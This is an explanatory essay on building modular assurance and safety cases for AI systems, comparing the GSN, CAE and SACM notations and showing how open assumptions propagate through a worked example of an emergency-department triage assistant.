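# Composing modular assurance cases for AI systems when some assumptions remain open

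## Assurance cases, modules and a worked example

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has a given property, together with its evidence and stated assumptions. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. British nuclear operators, railways and offshore oil companies have relied on safety cases for decades, and developers of the most capable AI models have used them since 2024. Large cases are made up of parts, often written by different teams. Each part relies on claims that it does not itself support, but that another part sometimes does. For AI systems, some of these claims still lack adequate support when a hospital or regulator has to decide whether the system should be used, so it is unclear how much the combined case establishes.

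*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), the vocabulary part of the international standard usually called 15026, formally defines an assurance case as an "auditable artefact that provides a convincing and sound argument for a claim", based on tangible evidence and in a given context. "Sound" has its logical meaning here. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true, and it is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The standard also defines an assurance argument, which links evidence and assumptions to a claim but needs only to be convincing and valid.

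The difference matters when even one assumption lacks support. A reviewer can still check that the argument is valid, but nobody yet knows whether it is sound. Under a strict reading of the definition, the argument counts as an assurance case only if the assumption turns out to be true. In everyday usage, engineers call the document an assurance case well before anyone knows whether the assumption is true.

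### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. ISO/IEC/IEEE expect a full claim to specify the property, the limits on its value, the uncertainty about that value, and the period and conditions in which the claim applies. "The software is safe" falls well short because it doesn't define the property or give any conditions.

The argument connects the claim to its support. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes it as a hierarchy of steps. Each step justifies one local claim from evidence, sub-claims or both, and further steps justify the sub-claims. The hierarchy need not be a tree, because one sub-claim or test report may support several steps, and a mistake in that report then weakens all of them. Evidence is the data the argument refers to: the results of tests, inspections, simulations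 and audits.

In a deductive step of an argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In a defeasible step, which Rushby calls "inductive", the premises support the conclusion, but new information can overturn it. He holds that an assurance case as a whole cannot amount to proof, because there is always uncertainty about some of its elements. This is hard to reconcile with the standard's demand for a valid argument. Rushby and Robin Bloomfield have since developed Assurance 2.0, a method intended to narrow the gap. According to Stroud's summary in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (2026), the method requires deductive steps and an explicit condition under which each inference holds.

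That condition is a side-claim, or warrant, which states why the sub-claims or evidence are enough for the conclusion. In Rushby's aviation example, an engineer argues that some element of an aircraft is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them. The conclusion follows only if the aircraft has no other mode of operation. A reviewer who examines only the evidence for each mode, and finds it all excellent, has not checked whether other modes exist.

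An assumption is a claim that part of a case relies on but does not support. Rushby points out that assumptions differ little from other sub-claims logically, since the conclusion needs all of them to be true. Some sub-claims make sense only under an assumption. For example, "x/y is greater than 3" means nothing if y is zero. In a case with many authors, the practical difference is who must support the claim. Discharging an assumption means supporting it with evidence or with a claim established elsewhere in the case. An assumption is open when no part of the case, evidence or accepted fact yet supports it adequately, and nobody has shown it to be false.

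A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. In the aviation example, someone might object that the engineer has not considered ground crews towing the aircraft with its systems half powered. Stroud explains that in Assurance 2.0 a defeater can have its own sub-case, which either supports the doubt or refutes it. Reviewers can then see which doubts the authors considered and how they answered them.

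### Where safety cases came from

According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, the British nuclear industry first adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. They were part of a wider change in regulation. Until the mid-1970s, in Stroud's account, British workplace safety rested on many prescriptive rules, which legislators had added over two centuries in response to events. New technology kept making these rules outdated. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 instead set goals and let those who ran the work decide how to meet them. Regulators then needed a way to judge whether operators had met the goals, and safety cases provided one.

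The practice spread in response to accidents. The Piper Alpha oil platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988, and after Lord Cullen's report, offshore operators had to submit a case showing that they had identified the major hazards and reduced the risks to people to a level as low as reasonably practicable. Railways adopted the same approach after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment. High-rise housing is the most recent addition, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

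The evidence that assurance cases work is weaker than their wide use suggests. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that industries adopt them on face validity and that critics are right to ask for better evidence of their effect. Safety cases can also become mere paperwork, a criticism made in the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006.

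Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most of this newer work justifies a model at the moment of release by citing tests that found nothing wrong with it. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is a small part of the argument for its safety.

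### Why large cases come in modules

No one person can write and maintain the case for a large system. Rushby therefore concludes that people working on one part should not have to know the internal details of another, though the whole must still be coherent. A module is a part of a case with its own top claim and a declared interface to the other parts. The interface lists the module's guarantees, the claims it provides to the rest of the case, and its assumptions, the claims it needs from elsewhere.

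The risk in this arrangement is that the team using a claim may interpret it differently from the team that established it, or assume different conditions. Rushby's remedy is to state the assumptions where a team defines the claim and check them wherever another team uses it. In 2015 he found that the common notations let a module refer to a claim in another module but had no tool support for that check.

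With AI systems, the modules often belong to different organisations. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model may know little about its training data, while the developer knows little about the hospital's wards. Habli and colleagues propose an architecture with separate arguments about ethics, the wider system in which a model works, models trained for one purpose, and general-purpose models. The arguments cannot stay wholly separate. In one of their examples, an AI system recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. The clinical argument includes a claim about not giving a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. That claim is partly supported by the technical argument, which covers how the developers penalised the system during training for recommending the drug to such patients.

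### Gaps in cases for AI systems

In traditional engineering, designers write a specification and analysts look for hazards in it with methods such as fault tree analysis, which works back from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Once engineers have validated the system against fixed requirements, the justification mostly stands until the design changes. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that modern AI disrupts nearly all of these premises. Developers train a model towards a low-level objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. Often there is also no settled right answer to test against, so evaluators argue instead that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces.

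Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, similarly concludes that hazard analysis becomes very difficult without a full specification or a view of how a model arrives at its outputs. Testing cannot fully compensate, because a badly behaved model may do well on the test cases and fail on inputs between them.

The system can also change after the case is complete. Many applications depend on a model that another company maintains, and Lee and colleagues note that the company may update it without notice. The hospital's case would then describe a configuration that is no longer in use. A model that keeps learning in use is even harder to assure, because its case would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe. Adelard consider this usually infeasible, so their analysis mostly concerns models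 whose training ends before deployment. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the assurance of AI agents, adds that AI tools may select, summarise or produce the evidence, and that changes may come too fast for people to update the case by hand.

Evidence about deployment is the scarcest, especially where safety depends on people. Many designs rely on a human to catch the machine's errors. Habli and colleagues describe how this can fail when the person cannot see why the AI reached its decision, or works in an organisation where staff do not feel safe disagreeing with the AI. Tests on the model alone cannot measure how often either happens.

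### The triage assistant

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI assistant in its emergency department. The assistant reads each arriving patient's data and rates how urgently the patient needs care. A nurse then re-examines the patients rated low. An urgent patient counts as missed if the assistant rates the patient low and the nurse does not correct the error. The top claim of the safety case is that the hospital misses at most 0.1% of urgent patients.

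Separate teams write three modules.

| Module | Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model rates at most 1% of urgent patients low | The data are complete; the patients are like those in the test set |
| Data | The model receives complete, recent data | None stated |
| Workflow | A nurse re-examines everyone with a low rating | None stated |

The data module's guarantee discharges the model module's assumption about complete data, and is stronger than the model module needs because it also covers how recent the data are. For the assumption about patients, suppose the hospital has compared its admissions with the test set and found adequate support. The example also assumes we know which patients are urgent and treats each percentage as exact, although a real case would have to state the uncertainty in both.

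The share of urgent patients that the hospital misses is then a product:

share missed = (share of urgent patients whom the model rates low) × (share of those patients whom the nurse also misses)

This holds even if the model and the nurse tend to err on the same patients, because the second factor covers only the urgent patients whom the model got wrong. To estimate that factor, the hospital asked nurses to re-examine such patients without seeing the model's rating, and they missed 5% of them. The product, 1% × 5% = 0.05%, is half of what the top claim allows. Out of 10,000 urgent patients, the model would rate at most 100 low and the nurses would miss about 5 of those, against a limit of 10.

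In daily use, however, the nurses see the model's rating. A nurse who reads "low" may look less carefully or hesitate to overrule the model, and the hospital has not measured how often this happens. The case therefore needs an open assumption that nurses who see the rating miss at most 10% of the urgent patients whom the model rated low. The limit is 10% because the model rates 1% of urgent patients low and the total must stay within 0.1% (0.1% ÷ 1% = 10%). This is twice the miss rate of the nurses in the trial. If the nurses miss 50%, the total is 1% × 50% = 0.5%, or 50 in 10,000 urgent patients, which is five times what the top claim allows.

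All three guarantees could be true while this happened. The model would still rate only 1% of urgent patients low, the data would still be complete, and a nurse would still re-examine everyone with a low rating. The workflow module covers staffing and procedure, so it guarantees that the examination takes place but not that the nurse does it well. The model team never studied nurses. Neither team had reason to think it was responsible for a claim about what happens when a nurse and the model work together, so that claim is missing.

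The step from the modules to the top claim also needs a side-claim that an urgent patient can be missed only if the patient gets a low rating and the nurse then makes an error. If some urgent patients with a middling rating waited for hours in a crowded corridor, the product would leave them out, and the hospital could miss more than 0.1% even if its nurses made no errors. The base version of the example assumes that the hospital has good support for this side-claim. The doubt about nurses who defer to the screen is a defeater because it gives a reason to distrust the 5% as a guide to daily practice, though it does not show that the true figure exceeds 10%.

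A second trial, in which nurses see the model's rating, could supply the missing evidence. Until the hospital runs one, its case supports a conditional claim: if nurses who see the rating miss at most 10% of the urgent patients whom the model rated low, the hospital misses at most 0.1% of all its urgent patients.

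## Open assumptions and how notations record them

The 10% limit on misses by nurses who see the rating is an open assumption, meaning that it lacks adequate support but nobody has shown it to be false. Support counts only if it holds in the circumstances where the case uses the claim. The nurses in the trial did not see the rating, so the trial leaves the assumption open.

"Adequately" leaves room for judgement. A hospital might accept weaker evidence for a four-week pilot than a regulator would for permanent use, so an assumption can be open for one reader and closed for another.

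An assumption stops being open when evidence discharges or refutes it. If a second trial found a miss rate of 7%, the hospital could drop the "if" from its claim. A rate of 30% would leave the case with a false premise. The hospital could also change the workflow so that it no longer needs the assumption. For example, it might mix low-rated patients into a larger group for re-examination, so that nurses could not tell which ones the model had rated low. The 5% from the first trial would then be a much better guide, though this would require many more examinations.

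### Five situations that look alike

A claim may lack support because its author has not yet developed it. A claim is undeveloped if its author can name the missing argument or evidence and could produce it without waiting for anyone else. The workflow module's guarantee that a nurse re-examines everyone with a low rating would have been undeveloped before the team audited its records.

Sometimes an author deliberately takes a claim as true, meaning that the author would call the case finished with the claim still unsupported. Such a claim is not open if it is an accepted fact, such as a rule of arithmetic. If it is only a convenient simplification, it stays open whatever the author intended, because a reviewer can refuse to accept it.

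Other claims need support from a party with knowledge or access that the author lacks. An author can identify these claims by asking who could produce the support, then looking for a matching guarantee from that party. The data team has a guarantee that matches the assumption about complete data. Without it, the model team would have an open assumption that it could not close itself.

A claim has an unresolved defeater if someone has stated a specific reason to doubt it and nobody has either answered that reason or shown that it is right. An example is the worry that nurses defer to the screen. A general lack of evidence does not count as a defeater.

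Finally, there are claims that nobody yet knows how to establish. A claim is of this kind if people who know the subject cannot describe a study or analysis that would be enough if it came out well. If they can describe one but it is too expensive, the claim is not of this kind. For example, if the triage model kept learning from each day's patients, the model team would have to guarantee the 1% limit for every later state of the model, which Adelard considers usually infeasible. Allowing more time or handing the claim to another team would not help much.

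A claim can pass several of these tests at once, because they concern different things: the progress of the work, the author's intentions, the division of responsibility, the objections and the available methods. The results for the triage claims are as follows.

| Claim | Situation | Current standing |
|---|---|---|
| The data are complete | Another party must support it | Discharged by the data module's guarantee |
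| The patients are like those in the test set | Undeveloped until the hospital compared its admissions | Discharged by evidence |
| Nurses who see the rating miss at most 10% of the urgent patients rated low | Undeveloped; no team responsible; unresolved defeater against the trial as evidence | Open |
| The hospital misses an urgent patient only after a low rating and a nurse's error | Side-claim with good support in the base version | Supported |
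| We know which patients are urgent, and the percentages are exact | Deliberately taken as true | Simplification; a real case would have to support or qualify it |

The nurse claim is undeveloped for the hospital, which could run the second trial. For the model team, it is another party's responsibility. It is not one of the claims that nobody knows how to establish, and a hospital that recorded it as one might never run the trial.

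### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, began at the University of York in the early 1990s, partly under the influence of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on argument. Its rules are in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), now in its third version. (SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British organisation.)

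A GSN diagram runs from the top claim down to the evidence. Rectangles contain claims, called goals, and circles contain references to evidence, called solutions. Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it. An author can place a strategy, in a parallelogram, between a goal and its sub-goals to explain the reasoning. Arrows with hollow heads lead to context (such as a definition of "urgent patient"), assumptions (in ovals marked A) and justifications (in ovals marked J) at the side. The arrows may not form a loop, since a goal would then support itself.

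An author who draws solid arrows from a goal to its sub-goals asserts that the goal is true if all the sub-goals are. The strategy only describes this inference. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warned authors not to make strategies "load-bearing", because nobody can properly support a claim that is hidden inside one. The author therefore needs to state a side-claim elsewhere, and in GSN can make it an extra sub-goal, attach it to the strategy as an assumption, or argue for it separately. GSN's rules also allow the author to leave the side-claim out.

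An assumption in GSN is narrower than an assumption in a module's interface. GSN draws an assumption as an oval and uses the oval for an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", meaning a claim deliberately taken as true. The assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the goal or strategy it is attached to. If the hospital put the nurse claim in an oval, readers would not see that the claim still needs support. A goal with a hollow diamond under it would be better, because the diamond marks an undeveloped line of argument.

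A small triangle marks an element as uninstantiated, meaning it still has a placeholder to fill, as in "Nurses who see the rating miss at most {X}%." Until someone chooses a number, the sentence is neither true nor false, so it cannot yet be an open assumption. An element can have both marks. Authors must fill in or remove the placeholders before they deliver the final case, unless they supply a template and the data to complete it.

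An assurance claim point marks a link or a document for which a separate argument gives the reasons for confidence. Its symbol is a solid square on an arrow or on a reference to a document. In the working group's example of an insulin pump, one such point concerns whether the design documents are trustworthy. The separate argument includes the claims that nobody has reported relevant faults in the word processor that produced the documents, and that testing the pump itself would expose an error in them. A reviewer who sees the square still has to check that the separate argument exists and is adequate.

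The third version of the standard shows a defeater as a dashed arrow from a counter-claim or counter-evidence to the part it challenges. A cross over an element or arrow means that the challenge has succeeded. The working group cautioned that it is easy to challenge valid evidence when the real problem is how someone uses it. In the nurses' case, there may be nothing wrong with the first trial, so the dashed arrow should point to the link between the trial and the claim about daily practice. The standard has no separate mark for an unresolved doubt, so readers have to infer it from a challenge without a cross. A machine-readable version of GSN by fortiss, a German research institute, has one property for "in doubt" and another for "defeated".

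GSN's modular extension records where a goal's support must come from. A module's author marks some goals as public, and other modules can refer to them through away goals. An away goal repeats the original claim word for word and names the module it comes from. That module must contain the support, and an author who uses an away goal also asserts that the two modules' contexts are consistent. If the source of support is not yet settled, the author can mark a goal "to be supported by contract". A goal cannot carry both this mark and the hollow diamond, so GSN distinguishes work the author has left undone from support that should come from elsewhere.

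A contract shows how goals in some modules support a goal in another. It can be a table or, if the match is not exact, a small argument. Whoever writes it has to match the goals, check that their contexts agree, confirm that every reference exists and decide whether the support is sufficient. In the working group's example, a goal must hold seven days a week but the supporting goal covers only Monday to Friday, so the contract would be invalid however good the weekday evidence was. The same check would reveal the mismatch if a hospital used the blind trial's 5% for nurses who can see the rating.

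Neither the diamond nor the contract mark shows whether anybody knows how to establish the claim. The working group advises authors who cannot find evidence to weaken the lowest claim until their evidence supports it, then revise every claim above it. The hospital could keep the claim "nurses who do not see the rating miss 5%", but its top claim would then cover only an emergency department where nurses do not see the rating.

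### Claims-Arguments-Evidence

Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence, or CAE, whose diagrams have one kind of node for each word in the name. CAE also has five standard blocks for building arguments, each for a different kind of step:

- Decomposition splits a claim about a whole into claims about its parts. The model team might show that the model rates at most 1% of urgent adults low, and the same for children.
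- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, as when "the hospital rarely misses urgent patients" becomes "the hospital misses at most 0.1% of urgent patients".
- Calculation derives one value from others. The hospital uses it to multiply the two miss rates.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another that is equivalent or close enough.
- Evidence incorporation links a claim directly to evidence, such as the trial result to the claim that nurses who did not see the rating missed 5%.

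The blocks have a place for a side-claim, so an author has to say why the step works. In the decomposition above, the side-claim is that the two groups include every patient. If the adult test set began at 18 and the children's stopped at 15, the side-claim would be false, and the claim about all patients would not follow even with perfect results in both groups.

The side-claim is also the natural place to record the doubt about the nurses. Suppose the hospital used a substitution block to extend a claim about nurses who do not see the rating to nurses who do. The side-claim would have to be that seeing the rating does not raise the miss rate above 10%. The hospital does not know whether that is true, but using the block would require it to write the claim down.

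CAE records less about unfinished work. If a case uses only CAE's three basic node types, an unsupported claim appears as a claim with nothing beneath it. Unless the author adds a note or a tool adds a status, the reader cannot tell whether the author forgot to support the claim, assumed it was true or expected another team to deal with it. Assurance 2.0, which builds on CAE, partly fills this gap with defeaters.

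### The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel

The Object Management Group, a consortium that writes software standards, publishes the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), or SACM. SACM defines which kinds of objects a model of an assurance case may contain and how they may relate, so that different software tools can store and exchange the same case. The formal version is still 2.3, from October 2023. The group released a beta of version 2.4 for information in September 2026.

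In SACM, a claim is one kind of assertion, and every assertion has a status. The Object Management Group defined six statuses for version 2.3.

| Status | Meaning | Triage example |
|---|---|---|
| asserted | Put forward by the author, who should support it; the default | The model rates at most 1% of urgent patients low |
| needsSupport | Further argument or evidence still to come | Nurses who see the rating miss at most 10% of the urgent patients rated low |
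| assumed | Taken as true by the author without further argument | We know which patients are urgent |
| axiomatic | True without any need for argument | The share missed cannot exceed 100% |
| defeated | Overturned by counter-evidence or counter-argument | The 10% limit, if a second trial found 30% |
| asCited | Takes its status from the claim it cites | The model module's reference to the data team's guarantee |

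"Asserted" is easy to misread because it is the default status. A claim that its author forgot to support has the same status as one with excellent evidence, so the reviewer has to check the support for each claim to tell them apart. An assertion also has only one status at a time. The hospital assumes the nurse claim is true to reach its conditional conclusion while also looking for evidence, but it cannot mark the claim as both "assumed" and "needsSupport". Marking it "needsSupport" is safer because it shows that the trial is still missing.

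SACM has no status for an unresolved defeater. A reviewer with a doubt can add a counter-argument or counter-evidence, which SACM flags as such, but the challenged claim should become "defeated" only if the doubt proves correct. A claim that nobody knows how to establish would have to be marked "needsSupport", the same status as a claim that needs another week's work.

SACM improves on a plain diagram by treating links as assertions too, so the hospital can link the first trial to the nurse claim and mark the link itself "needsSupport". In GSN, an arrow from a goal to a solution means that the evidence is enough, so the hospital would have to either leave out the trial or overstate what it shows and then challenge the arrow. SACM also allows claims about an assertion, such as how much confidence to place in it, which serve a similar purpose to GSN's assurance claim points.

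SACM's version of a module is an argument package. A team can give its package one or more interfaces, each citing the claims that the team wants a particular audience to see. The Object Management Group likened an interface to a public header file, which lists what other programmers can use in a program without showing how it works. A binding joins packages through their interfaces and can include an argument for why they fit together. Under SACM, a package that contains other packages can contain nothing else. If the hospital placed the three teams' packages inside a larger one, the overall argument would therefore need a package of its own.

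"AsCited" is useful at these joins between modules. If the data team discovered a faulty feed and changed its guarantee from "asserted" to "needsSupport", every claim that cites the guarantee would take on the new status. A GSN away goal repeats the wording of a claim, so a reader has to open the other module to see the status of its support.

### One fragment in three notations

The hospital's conditional argument, with its side-claim written out, looks like this in each notation.

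| Part of the argument | GSN | CAE | SACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital misses at most 0.1% of urgent patients | Goal | Claim | Claim, asserted |
| The model rates at most 1% of urgent patients low | Away goal that names the model module | Claim, with the model team's argument beneath it | Claim, asCited, from the model package |
| Nurses who see the rating miss at most 10% of those patients | Goal with a hollow diamond | Claim with nothing beneath it | Claim, needsSupport |
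| The overall share is the product of the two rates | Strategy | Calculation block | Reasoning attached to the inference |
| The hospital misses an urgent patient only after a low rating and a nurse's error | Extra sub-goal with a solution | Side-claim with evidence | Extra claim, asserted, with evidence |

GSN, CAE and SACM all preserve the claims and the link between them. GSN shows most clearly which team supplies what and which part is unfinished. CAE is the most likely to make an author state why the step works. SACM records the statuses in a form that software can search, so before a review meeting the hospital could list every claim that still needs support. None of the three has a standard place to record who will run the second trial and what result would be good enough, so the authors have to put this in the text, since a regulator would probably ask about it next.

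Moving a case between notations can blur these distinctions. The SCSC's mapping between GSN and SACM treats a GSN goal as a SACM claim with additional attributes, including whether it is public and whether it is undeveloped. A tool that kept only the basic SACM claim would lose both attributes unless it recorded them another way. In a draft annex for SACM 2.4, the Object Management Group acknowledged that the two notations do not correspond one to one. An element that is "uninstantiated" in GSN, for instance, is "abstract" in SACM.

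### A tidy diagram with an invalid argument

The GSN standard states that using the notation does not establish the truth of an argument. Its definition of an arrow makes each step sound deductive, since true sub-goals are supposed to establish the goal. However, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, in its guidance on reviews, described assurance arguments as generally inductive, with conclusions that are probable at best. An arrow looks the same whether the step is deductive or inductive, and it does not show how strongly the sub-goals support the goal, though researchers have proposed ways to add numbers for this.

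In the working group's four-stage review, the reviewer works out what the argument is, checks its form, asks whether it includes enough explanation, and only then criticises the reasoning. Checking the form means looking for circular arguments, unsupported claims, stray evidence and disconnected pieces. Software can do some of this, but only if it applies the right rules. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021) leaves the rules for valid diagrams to the main standard, so a file may fit the data model and still break those rules.

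Criticising the reasoning takes knowledge of the subject. A reviewer might ask whether the evidence covers the whole claim, whether two reports that seem separate rely on the same flawed model, or whether tests of an old software version are relevant to a new one. The hospital would face this last question whenever the developer updated the AI model.

Suppose the hospital's first diagram had the 0.1% claim at the top, the strategy "argument over the three modules" beneath it, and then three away goals, one for each module's guarantee. Each goal has good evidence in its own module. The diagram passes the checks of form because it has no loops or hollow diamonds and every reference leads to a public goal. But if the nurses missed too many of the patients they re-examined, the top claim could be false even though all three goals were true. A reader would see no sign of this gap in the diagram,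 because an author can only mark a claim that somebody has written down.

The argument in the table's fragment is valid, even though the fragment looks less finished because one of its goals has a hollow diamond. If every claim beneath the top one is true, the top claim must be true.

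## Joining modules through assumptions and guarantees

A module's argument shows that its guarantee is true if its assumptions are true. Computer scientists write a module as a pair (A, G), where A is its assumptions and G is its guarantee. They call the method of combining these pairs assume-guarantee reasoning. For the model module in the triage example, A contains the assumptions about complete data and similar patients, and G is the 1% limit on urgent patients rated low.

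Suppose half the blood pressure readings went missing and the model rated 20% of urgent patients low. The model team's assumption-guarantee pair would still be correct, because the team claimed nothing about incomplete data. Whoever joins the modules therefore has to find out whether each assumption holds and, if some may not, what the top claim depends on.

### The triage modules, step by step

The hospital's argument for the 0.1% claim also pairs assumptions with a guarantee. The guarantee is the top claim, and the assumptions are everything the calculation takes from elsewhere. Together, the parts of the case rely on seven assumptions.

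| Assumption | Which part relies on it | Available support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data are complete | Model module | Data module guarantees complete, recent data | Discharged |
| The patients are like those in the test set | Model module | Hospital's comparison of its admissions | Discharged |
| The model rates at most 1% of urgent patients low | Top argument | Model module's guarantee | Discharged |
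| A nurse re-examines everyone with a low rating | Top argument | Workflow module's guarantee | Discharged |
| Nurses who see the rating miss at most 10% of the urgent patients rated low | Top argument | None that fits | Open |
| The hospital misses an urgent patient only after a low rating and a nurse's error | Top argument | Hospital's evidence for the side-claim | Discharged |
| We know which patients are urgent, and the percentages are exact | Model module and top argument | None | Simplification |

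For each assumption, the hospital looks for a matching guarantee or piece of evidence and checks whether it is strong enough. A guarantee is strong enough if the assumption holds whenever the guarantee holds. For example, a guarantee of "at most 0.5%" would discharge an assumption of "at most 1%", but "at most 2%" would not.

The hospital also checks that the support holds in the context where the case uses it. The blind trial passes the strength check for the nurse claim but fails this context check.

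Finally, the hospital traces each guarantee back to the assumptions behind it. The top argument uses the model's 1%, so it also depends on complete data and on patients like those in the test set. If nobody had compared the hospital's admissions with the test set, the top claim would also depend on that unchecked similarity, even though it mentions neither the model nor a test set.

Two assumptions are left: the 10% limit, and the simplification about urgency and exact percentages, which the example sets aside.

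### The remaining assumptions

The general rule is short. Let T be the top claim and R the set of remaining assumptions:

R = (all assumptions of the top argument and of the modules it uses) − (all assumptions that the case discharges)

The joined case is then the pair (R, T), which means that T is true if everything in R is true. Suppose everything in R is true and the evidence is right. Then any module whose assumptions are all either in R or supported by evidence has a true guarantee. That guarantee may establish the last assumption another module needs, which makes the second module's guarantee true as well, and the reasoning continues upwards until it reaches T.

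When one module's guarantee discharges another's assumption, the case takes on the assumptions of the module that supplied the guarantee. If the data team later noted that its guarantee depends on the hospital's network staying up, that assumption would be added to R unless somebody supported it. The data module's interface lists its assumptions as "none stated", which could mean that the team looked and found none or that it never looked.

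An assumption that no other module can discharge may become a restriction on how people use the system. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of a component that detects workers with an infrared camera. The component works only if body heat is detectable through the workers' clothes, so the manufacturer might have to restrict what they wear. Such a restriction is effective when users can control and check the condition. A hospital can forbid the assistant's use for children, but writing the 10% limit into the instructions won't make it true.

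### Same words, different meanings

The data module's guarantee matches the model module's assumption only if both teams mean the same thing by "complete". Suppose the data team calls a record complete when every field has a value, and the software fills in a normal blood pressure if nobody has taken one yet. The model team calls a record complete only when somebody has measured every value. A patient who arrives in shock could then have a record that is complete by the data team's definition but shows a normal blood pressure that nobody measured. The guarantee would be true and the assumption false, even though they are worded identically.

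Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, blames undeclared assumptions and context for unsafe reuse of components, and cites the Ariane 5 rocket. The rocket was lost on its first flight in 1996, after engineers reused software from Ariane 4, which flew a different trajectory. Kelly therefore wants a module's interface to list all the context its argument relies on, including any that first appears deep inside the module, along with any assumptions in its evidence, such as those made in a test or analysis. Module authors would like to hide such details behind a simple interface, but a team working on another module may need to know them, for example that a default blood pressure is used.

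Denney and Pai (2022), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, use a "qualified claim" as the unit of argument, meaning a claim together with its context, assumptions and justifications. For instance, the claim that a software function is correct comes with the specification the function should meet, the assumption that the specification is valid, and an explanation of why the function's correctness matters to safety. A team that copied the claim without the specification could not tell what "correct" meant.

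### Assumptions that contradict each other

Suppose the hospital added the assumption that nurses cannot see the rating, so that it could use the trial's 5%. The workflow team assumes that nurses can see the rating, because it tells them whom to re-examine. The joined claim would be that the hospital misses at most 0.1% of urgent patients if nurses both can and cannot see the rating, a condition that can never be met.

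This claim is true but worthless. An if-then claim is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. No hospital can meet both assumptions, so nothing that happens in one could make the claim false. Under the same assumptions, a claim that the hospital misses nobody would also be true, and so would a claim that it misses everybody. Software that checks only whether a conclusion follows from its premises would accept all three.

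To rule this out, a reviewer has to find a possible situation in which all the remaining assumptions and all the guarantees are true together. Comparing two assumptions at a time is not enough. Suppose one module assumes at least 60 low-rated patients per shift, another that each re-examination takes at least 10 minutes, and a third that one nurse does them all in an eight-hour shift. Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot, because 60 re-examinations would take at least 10 hours.

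Kelly's procedure can catch such a conflict. It joins two modules, then joins the result to the next, so the reviewer compares each new module with everything collected so far. Kelly admits that this check is hard to carry out, though easy to state. One module may contain a fault tree for a system, and another may contain an analysis of the same system that works forward from each component's failure to its effects. The same failure may appear in both under different assumptions. Evidence can also conflict with context, as when one team's calculation treats two parts of the system as independent and another team's diagram shows that they depend on each other.

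### Modules that support each other in a circle

Suppose the hospital uses the nurses' corrections to adjust the cut-off below which the model rates a patient low. The model team guarantees that the model rates at most 1% of urgent patients low, assuming that the nurses catch at least 90% of these errors. The nursing team guarantees that they catch at least 90%, assuming that the model rates at most 1% of urgent patients low, because more errors than that would overwhelm them. Each guarantee matches the other team's assumption, so a reviewer who only checked for matches would find no unmatched assumptions.

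But the model might rate 6% of urgent patients low while the nurses catch only half of them. Both teams' pairs would still be correct, because each team's assumption would be false. The hospital would miss 6% × 50% = 3% of its urgent patients, 30 times the limit. The reasoning behind the rule for R fails here because neither module's guarantee can be established before the other's.

Ordering the claims in time can repair the argument. Suppose the hospital sets the cut-off at the start of each month from the previous month's corrections, and a separate test supports the model's 1% for January. The nurses can then rely on the model in January, the February cut-off can rely on the nurses' work in January, and so on. Each claim now depends only on earlier claims. This is a proof by induction, so it needs the January test as its starting point. It also needs each month's guarantee to be at least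 as strong as the previous month's. If the January corrections only supported a limit of 1.1% for February, the nursing team's assumption would fail and the argument would stop.

Two modules can rely on each other without making the argument circular because, as Kelly points out, they can support each other in separate parts of their arguments. For example, the data module could rely on the workflow module for the claim that nurses enter readings promptly, while the workflow module relied on the data module for the claim that the list of low-rated patients is up to date. Neither claim has to support the other. A reviewer has to trace individual claims to find a real circle, because a diagram with one arrow per pair of modules can make a valid case look circular.

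### From avionics to an autonomous ferry

Kelly wrote about aircraft in which many functions share computers and engineers can move functions from one computer to another. Writing a new safety case for every arrangement would have cancelled out much of the benefit of this design. The proposed interface has seven parts: the claims a module supports, its evidence, its context, the claims it still needs support for, and the claims, evidence and context it takes from other named modules. Kelly compares these to the "rely" and "guarantee" conditions programmers use to specify parts of a program.

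An engineer joining two modules makes much the same checks as for a GSN contract and looks for matching claims in both directions. Kelly calls the claims that still need support "loose ends" and requires authors to resolve them all before calling an argument fully supported. In an unfinished case, the remaining loose ends belong in R. Kelly counts an assumption in a GSN oval as context, not as a loose end, so a reviewer also has to add to R any such assumption that readers may not accept.

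Sometimes the available guarantee is stated in different terms from the assumption. In one of Kelly's examples, a system's safety case requires software that meets an integrity level from a British defence standard, but the software team can only show that it meets an assurance level from civil aviation. Kelly inserts a module between them that breaks both levels down into specific requirements, such as those on testing, and argues from one set to the other. Denney and Pai use the term "glue arguments" for arguments that people write by hand to connect ready-made fragments. The 5% trial could support the 10% assumption only through a glue argument like Kelly's, and the hospital has no evidence for one.

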